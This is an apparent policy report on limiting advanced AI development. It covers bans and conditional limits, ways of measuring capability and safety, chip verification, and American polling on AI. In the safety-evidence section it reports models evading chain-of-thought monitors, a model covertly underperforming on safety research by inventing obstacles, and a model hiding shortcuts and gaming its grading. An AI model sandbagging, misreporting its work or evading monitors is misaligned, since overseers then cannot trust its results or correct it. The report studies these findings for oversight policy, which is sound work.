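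Even a four-month delay would be worthwhile, counting only people alive today, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a full year's delay. Whether it would do so depends on how companies used the time. Anthropic says its own delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, though this does not show that its next model will be aligned.

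People who think nobody can ever control superintelligence believe that a speed limit, however long it lasts, only postpones the danger, and that only a ceiling or a ban would be enough.

### How a ban could last

Congress could repeal a ban on superintelligence as easily as it passed one, so a lasting ban would need support that survives elections. Aguirre thinks political will is the main thing missing and expects it to come from people realizing what companies are building. Some people in the industry already support a ban. According to the Los Angeles Times, current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

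The political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied how the taboo on using nuclear weapons came to last. She argued that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use them again after 1945, since it fought several wars against countries that had none. Over several decades, antinuclear campaigners and governments without nuclear weapons helped make using them seem unacceptable, and American leaders came to share this view or at least to fear the reaction if they ignored it.

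A taboo against building superintelligence, like the one against using nuclear weapons, would make a ban much harder to repeal, but it would be difficult to create. The nuclear taboo grew after people had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas a ban on superintelligence is meant to take effect before any comparable disaster. The nuclear taboo also let governments keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would require them not to build it.

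A conditional limit could be a more realistic first step. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach than their ban. People like Steinhauser might support a prohibition that ended when scientists could show that superintelligence was safe. If they never could, the prohibition would last as long as a ban.

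## Measuring capability and safety for a conditional limit

To apply a conditional limit, regulators have to measure how capable a model is, so they can tell when it reaches the limit, and whether it is safe enough for its developer to go further. Both are harder to measure for AI than for drugs, where regulators can measure a dose exactly and count the patients who fall ill in a trial. AI has no agreed unit of capability, and nobody can run a trial to see how often a superintelligence escapes human control.

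### Training compute

A fixed ceiling on training compute gradually becomes looser, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

One cause is better algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, three years after a government set a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, a developer could stay below it and still build a model that would originally have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁸. To hold the permitted capability steady, the government would have to cut the ceiling by almost two thirds every year.

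Algorithms may now be improving faster than that. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, so a regulator who tracked only training compute would have missed the change. METR guessed that AI itself was speeding up the research.

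Developers can also improve a model's results by spending computing power after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better if it writes more of them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

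These are the costs of running a model, so they don't measure training compute, but they indicate how quickly an expensive ability can spread. If a dangerous task took $1 million of computing power when a limit came into force, only a large organization could afford it. At Epoch AI's rate, the same task would cost less than $6,000 two years later.

A third cause is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less compute because someone else has already developed the stronger model. A ceiling that counts only the compute used to train the copy will therefore understate the copy's capability.

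Distillation may partly explain why open-weight models, which anyone can download, stay close behind the best private ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A conditional limit that covers the leading companies but not those who publish weights may therefore delay a dangerous ability by only about half a year.

Regulators can still use training compute to decide which developers to examine, because a training run of 10²⁷ operations is always deliberate. But they need a different measure for capability itself.

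### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposed thresholds rely partly on a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the negative of the average logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually appeared.

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.04. The perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.04, or about 2.8, so the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

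Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The third column below converts them into the average probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with this level |
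|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A more recent model | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity wouldn't loosen as algorithms became more efficient, because better algorithms improve perplexity. Developers can also track perplexity during training and could stop when the model reached an agreed score, while most other tests have to wait until the model is ready to use.

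Pachocki concedes several defects.

- *Scores from different companies are hard to compare.* Developers test on different text, and they also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another's average three bytes and its model scores 0.66. The second model seems better, but its score per byte is 0.22 and the first model's is 0.20, so the first predicts the same text better.
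- *Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.* Nobody knew in advance which score would bring new results in mathematics, and nobody knows which would make a model dangerous.
- *It misses progress after pretraining.* Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- *Nobody knows the lowest possible score.* Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, but an equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. Equal steps in the score could therefore mean larger and larger jumps in ability.

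The third defect is the most serious for a limit, because a ceiling based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That progress came from later training and reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between the two models, which are almost three years apart. He also notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent improvement may partly be an artifact of the measurement.

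Companies can solve the comparison problem if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies divide text into tokens in the same way, so their scores are comparable. For companies that divide it differently, Microsoft suggests reporting the score per byte. A limit would also need text that developers had not seen, because a model trained on that text would predict it unusually well.

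According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date. He would use perplexity alongside other measurements, which is sensible because a developer that reached the agreed score could otherwise keep improving its model in ways the score doesn't reflect.

### Task length

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

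This gives a rough way to judge the waiting periods that companies and lawmakers have discussed. The table shows how far the frontier would normally advance during each.

| Wait | Share of a doubling | Growth from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | About 30 hours |
| 60 days | 0.55 | About 39 hours |
| 90 days | 0.82 | About 48 hours |

These figures are the most progress that a single wait could hold back. The real effect is probably smaller, because the company's other research would continue, and so would its rivals'. If two thirds of the work continued as before, a 60-day wait would hold back less than a fifth of a doubling.

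The time horizon also has problems as a measure of capability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could throw off a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress at the current rate.

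A speed limit tied to how fast time horizons were growing would therefore have a firmer basis than a ceiling at a particular number of hours. But the growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A larger problem is that models do much better on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which all mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up elsewhere. METR has added tasks that need more judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

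Companies' internal records also suggest that models are less capable in everyday research than METR's estimate implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, far shorter than METR's 27 hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

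In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The criticism about capability is fair if people read the chart as a forecast of how AI will perform at work. The criticism about speed is harder to accept, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months.

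The measure regulators should use depends on the danger. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, so tests with checkable answers are a reasonable guide to a model's ability to help hackers. Recursive self-improvement also takes judgment about what to research, so data like OpenAI's is a better guide to it. But that data comes from inside the company, so regulators would need some way to check it.

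### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check the physical side of AI development fairly well. Satellite images show large data centers and their cooling equipment. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and electricity companies notice customers of that size. Governments could also keep a register of where advanced chips are.

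It is hard to tell from outside what a data center's chips are doing, because training a model looks much like answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether those records accounted for the fingerprints from a sample of chips.

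Inspectors could rely on a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and a company secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip in the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this works only if the register of chips is complete, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

A stricter ceiling is also harder to verify. Performing 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take nearly 120,000 H100s running at peak speed. Performing 10²⁵, the threshold in the Sanders bill, would take about 1,200, which a company could hide in an ordinary data center. The stricter ceiling would forbid more models, but inspectors would catch a smaller share of violators. They also can't see new algorithms from outside, and they may have trouble telling whether someone has trained a model on another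 company's outputs.

For these, outsiders need access to the company itself. METR got an unusual amount, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason, since helping rivals go faster would defeat the purpose of a limit. A government agency could avoid the problem by reading the evidence without publishing it, as drug regulators do with trade secrets.

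Even people with good access may disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has one for dramatic acceleration, which applies when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. After reading METR's published assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion. Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon reach the threshold. On November 10 it said it had reached it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

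METR's assessment took about 11 weeks, longer than a 60-day wait. If outside evaluators had to finish a similar study before a company could use a new model for research, they would need most of the 90 days that Amodei suggests as a maximum, or would have to start before the model was ready.

### Evidence that a model is safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example of what a developer can currently offer to meet its burden of proof. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm from any misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

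Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low. It says it could be wrong if its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, if their behavior changes suddenly as they grow, or if they recognize tests more often than it thinks.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. They had only the company's internal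 report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

Given these findings, a regulator who asked only whether the current model was dangerous would probably have let Anthropic continue. But a model that is safe because it can't do much harm gives little evidence that its successor will be safe. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that reassurance won't last long, so a conditional limit has to test safeguards and alignment directly.

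#### What a passed test proves

How much a good test result should reassure people depends on how often the tests would catch a dangerous model. Suppose, for example, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes.

| Share of dangerous models that the tests catch | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
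| 10% | 9.1% |

In the last row, people have learned almost nothing from the tests. Repeating the tests doesn't help much if each one misses the same dangers. To bring the remaining risk below 1%, the tests would have to catch about 91% of dangerous models.

Several findings from 2026 suggest that this share is low or falling for some kinds of test. One of the most important tools is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on it because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, have become better at controlling how they reason, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

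OpenAI reported a similar trend in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. The model got past the company's monitors in some tests, though mostly when testers had instructed it to try. OpenAI also says its alignment tests show that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Both results can be true, which makes it hard to write a condition for lifting a limit, because Astra would pass a condition based on how well it behaved but might fail one based on how well people could check its behavior.

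*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how a training mistake can weaken monitoring. In one training run, Google accidentally included the model's written reasoning in a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could easily have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google published this to explain why it does not normally penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

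A regulator could therefore require developers who use a model's reasoning as evidence of safety to disclose whether they trained on that reasoning, including by accident.

#### When AI helps with the safety research

Developers also want AI to do much of the research that would make stronger models safe. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some of this research without saying so. Employees had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied only how it described their purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

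The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The company's monitors mostly missed the behavior. OpenAI argues that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. This is a reasonable defense of the model's doubts, but not of its failure to mention them. A researcher who gets a refusal can ask someone else, but one who unknowingly gets a bad result may conclude that a good safety method doesn't work.

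The gap could also make a limit less useful, because the extra time helps less if safety research goes slowly. In Li Gan's model, a regulator can keep its promises about both risk and delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Astra's success rate on safety work was about 63% of its rate on capabilities work. The comparison is very rough, because success on coding tasks is a crude measure of research productivity, but it suggests that the margin may be small.

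#### What a condition could require

Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The two main ways of training models to behave well both have weaknesses. Developers can reward good behavior during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on the situations the training covers. They can also build on examples of good behavior in the text a model first learns from, but intensive training afterwards can teach the model to bend the principles in those examples to reach its goals.

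According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and recording how each test was set up so that others can repeat it. It also warns that some tests give high scores for the wrong behavior. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but would fail people who needed help.

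Regulators could measure OpenAI's first criterion, whether people can still monitor a model, by having one team secretly train models with known flaws and asking another team to find them. If the second team found the flaw in all of 32 such models, regulators could be about 95% confident that its methods catch at least 91% of models like those, the share required in the invented example. If it missed even one, regulators would have to test more models to reach the same confidence.

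This would be a much clearer condition than "scientific consensus", and a developer could work toward it. Its main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, especially in models more capable than any the testers have studied. Regulators would therefore have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, and treat the result as an upper limit on how well the monitors perform.

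## What the public and AI researchers say they want

If beneficial AI is AI that learns and serves human preferences, it should take account of what people want to happen to AI itself. Opinion polls are the most direct evidence of this. In most polls, most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but far fewer want them to stop. Other answers depend heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers.

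### The pace of development

In February 2026, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The rest were mostly unsure. In October, 64% said "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Amodei and other company leaders had called for a slowdown between the two polls, but opinion had hardly moved.

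Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want anyone to restrict it. Quinnipiac University, which does not campaign on AI, asked in September 2026 what AI companies in the United States should do. In the resulting poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about three quarters of respondents wanted some kind of limit, with 47% wanting companies to slow down and 30% wanting them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The other 23% chose one of two other options or gave no answer.

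A Politico poll in the same month offered a simpler choice. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Many of those who chose a pause might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

### A ban, a pause or guardrails

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that people's answers depend on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between three policies, two at a time (exact wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). The first was no regulation, with only users responsible for illegal activity. The second was guardrails, which would require companies to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks such as bioweapons and loss of human control. The third was a "ban", which would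 make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved that they would be safe. Under this report's definitions, the ban is a conditional limit.

Two other polls asked about superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the proposal by Sanders and Casar (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Its respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that included the claim that critics warn of extreme risks.

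| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Ban" or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | "Ban" or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
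| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, about 34% only once it is safe and controllable, 16% through normal business or faster |

Support for the AI Policy Institute's ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. These results are consistent, because a voter who likes guardrails best and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first case and guardrails in the second. The 63% therefore suggests that voters would accept a ban if the only alternative were no regulation, and the 21% is a better guide to how many want one. Data for Progress offered no alternative, so its 68% is more comparable to the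 63%. Its question also combined two policies, so the result doesn't show how many supporters wanted the permanent ban.

However, 82% of the AI Policy Institute's voters agreed with another conditional limit, that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control. At least 48% must have both agreed with this statement and chosen guardrails over the ban, since 82 + 66 − 100 = 48. They may have objected to stopping at today's level, or to the word "ban". They may also have agreed with the statement because it was presented without an opposing view, as survey respondents often do.

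The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, has a stake in these results. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, it advocates "a more cautious path" for AI, and its director has described guardrails as a third way between stopping AI and leaving companies alone. But pollsters with no such stake found a similar preference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China.

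Support is often lower when a pollster mentions downsides. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that Congress should deal with the risk of losing control of AI, in response to a question that gave no counterargument. Support was 59% for government safety testing after respondents read that it might slow American AI development, and 55% for shared safety standards with other countries after they read that China might continue without restrictions. The questions covered different policies, so the downsides may explain only part of the drop. Quinnipiac, however, found that 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

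That wording doesn't specify how long the slowdown would last, and a month is very different from ten years. A pollster could learn more by asking how long people would wait for a new cancer treatment in exchange for a given reduction in risk.

### Who should set the limit?

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to restrain themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% had at least some trust in the companies' leaders, and 74% had little or none. In November 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted the companies "to adequately prioritize safety", and 12% did while 70% did not (*National AI Toplines*, 2025).

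Most people also want more government regulation of AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. But about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to the poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI, even though most favor caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, found that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China.

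People are even more evenly divided on international limits. Fox News (2026) found in a May poll that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. This division is a serious obstacle to a ban, which would achieve much less if rival countries did not agree to it.

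Distrust of government is less common in some other countries. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη φοβίζει τους ανθρώπους σε όλο τον κόσμο*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports on a Pew survey of 25 countries from the spring of 2025. Across those countries, 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States. Trust was much higher in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. In no country did more than 30% feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. The questions measured worry and trust, not whether people want a ceiling or a pause.

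### How firm are these opinions?

Many people answering these polls know little about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults in which using AI seemed to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

Ignorance does not seem to explain the demand for limits, though. The Future of Life Institute tested what respondents knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 72% thought companies should never develop superhuman AI or should do so only once it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, so people who had read about its dangers were likely to score higher. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that learning about AI in general makes people more cautious.

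Respondents rated possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI as good or bad, and 23% rated the potential extinction of humanity as a bad reason. A few may have believed this, but others probably answered by mistake, meaning that extinction itself is bad.

National totals are more stable than individual answers. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in each survey since. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart. On four questions, the correlation between their first and second answers was between 0.55 and 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. Many people evidently changed their answers, but the changes largely cancelled out. One exception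 was opposition to new local data centers, which rose from 49% to 61%.

How pollsters recruit people also matters. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can volunteer for, and found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Annenberg, which uses random sampling, found the opposite when it asked a similar question in its summer survey, where 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The questions differed, but a reversal that large is a reason to distrust the age breakdowns in volunteer polls.

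Even a sincere opinion may not affect how someone votes. Quinnipiac found that nearly three quarters of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the same poll, 27% thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, so most of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. Politicians could safely ignore such voters unless the candidates were otherwise hard to tell apart.

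### AI researchers and employees

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) is the best-known survey of AI researchers, though it is now out of date. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About 35% wanted AI to develop more slowly, about 35% wanted it to develop faster and 27% were content with the pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers*. Those who wanted it much faster outnumbered those who wanted it much slower by three to one. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Researchers agreed much more widely that work on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority than they did on the pace of development.

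No survey of similar size seems to have replaced the 2023 survey of AI researchers on the question of pace. In a July 2025 comment on *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent researchers' views.

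The closest successor is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

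An expert who is optimistic about AI may still support limits, since they might expect AI to go well because governments will regulate it. Experts may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers disagreed about how to govern it, and those at universities were more skeptical that automation would cause explosive growth. The sample is too small to establish what the profession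 as a whole wants.

AI company employees who speak publicly are often more worried. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, said the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. People who resign or sign letters such as July's *Pacing the Frontier* are not a random sample, so their colleagues may be less worried.

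People who work in AI may not have settled views either. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group listed. Even more of them supported slow and heavily regulated development, their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

### Do people who want limits expect benefits?

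Many people who want limits on AI also expect it to do good. In Annenberg's survey from February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it, so at least 22% of adults held both views. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, while 56% thought companies should never develop such AI or should wait until it was safe. At least 39% therefore saw a good reason to build it and still wanted a limit.

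Many people who are optimistic about AI also want limits on it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 34% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and all but 14% of respondents supported independent safety standards that might slow development. Even if everyone in that 14% was an optimist, at least about three fifths of the optimists supported the standards. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of the people who used AI most said the government had regulated it too little.

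This is good evidence that people do not see limits and benefits as opposites, but much weaker evidence that they can have both, because people often want things that are hard to combine, such as lower taxes and better public services. Their expectations of AI are also mixed. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% of Americans thought that AI in science would make life better for the average person and 35% thought it would make life worse, but 59% thought it would cross boundaries that people should not cross.

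People also seem less eager for the benefits of superhuman AI than for those of expert-level AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, compared with 83% for curing diseases with expert-level AI. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since some people want diseases cured but do not want to live forever.

Doubts about who will benefit may also make people more willing to wait. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, reported by Dataconomy, 64% doubted that AI's benefits would be widespread. Jones's economic model implies that people with low incomes have more reason to gamble on AI-driven growth. Yet lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit, according to a computer scientist commenting on an April 2025 survey for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). The model could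 still be right, because it assumes that growth makes everyone richer, and people who expect the gains to go to someone else have much less reason to take the risk.
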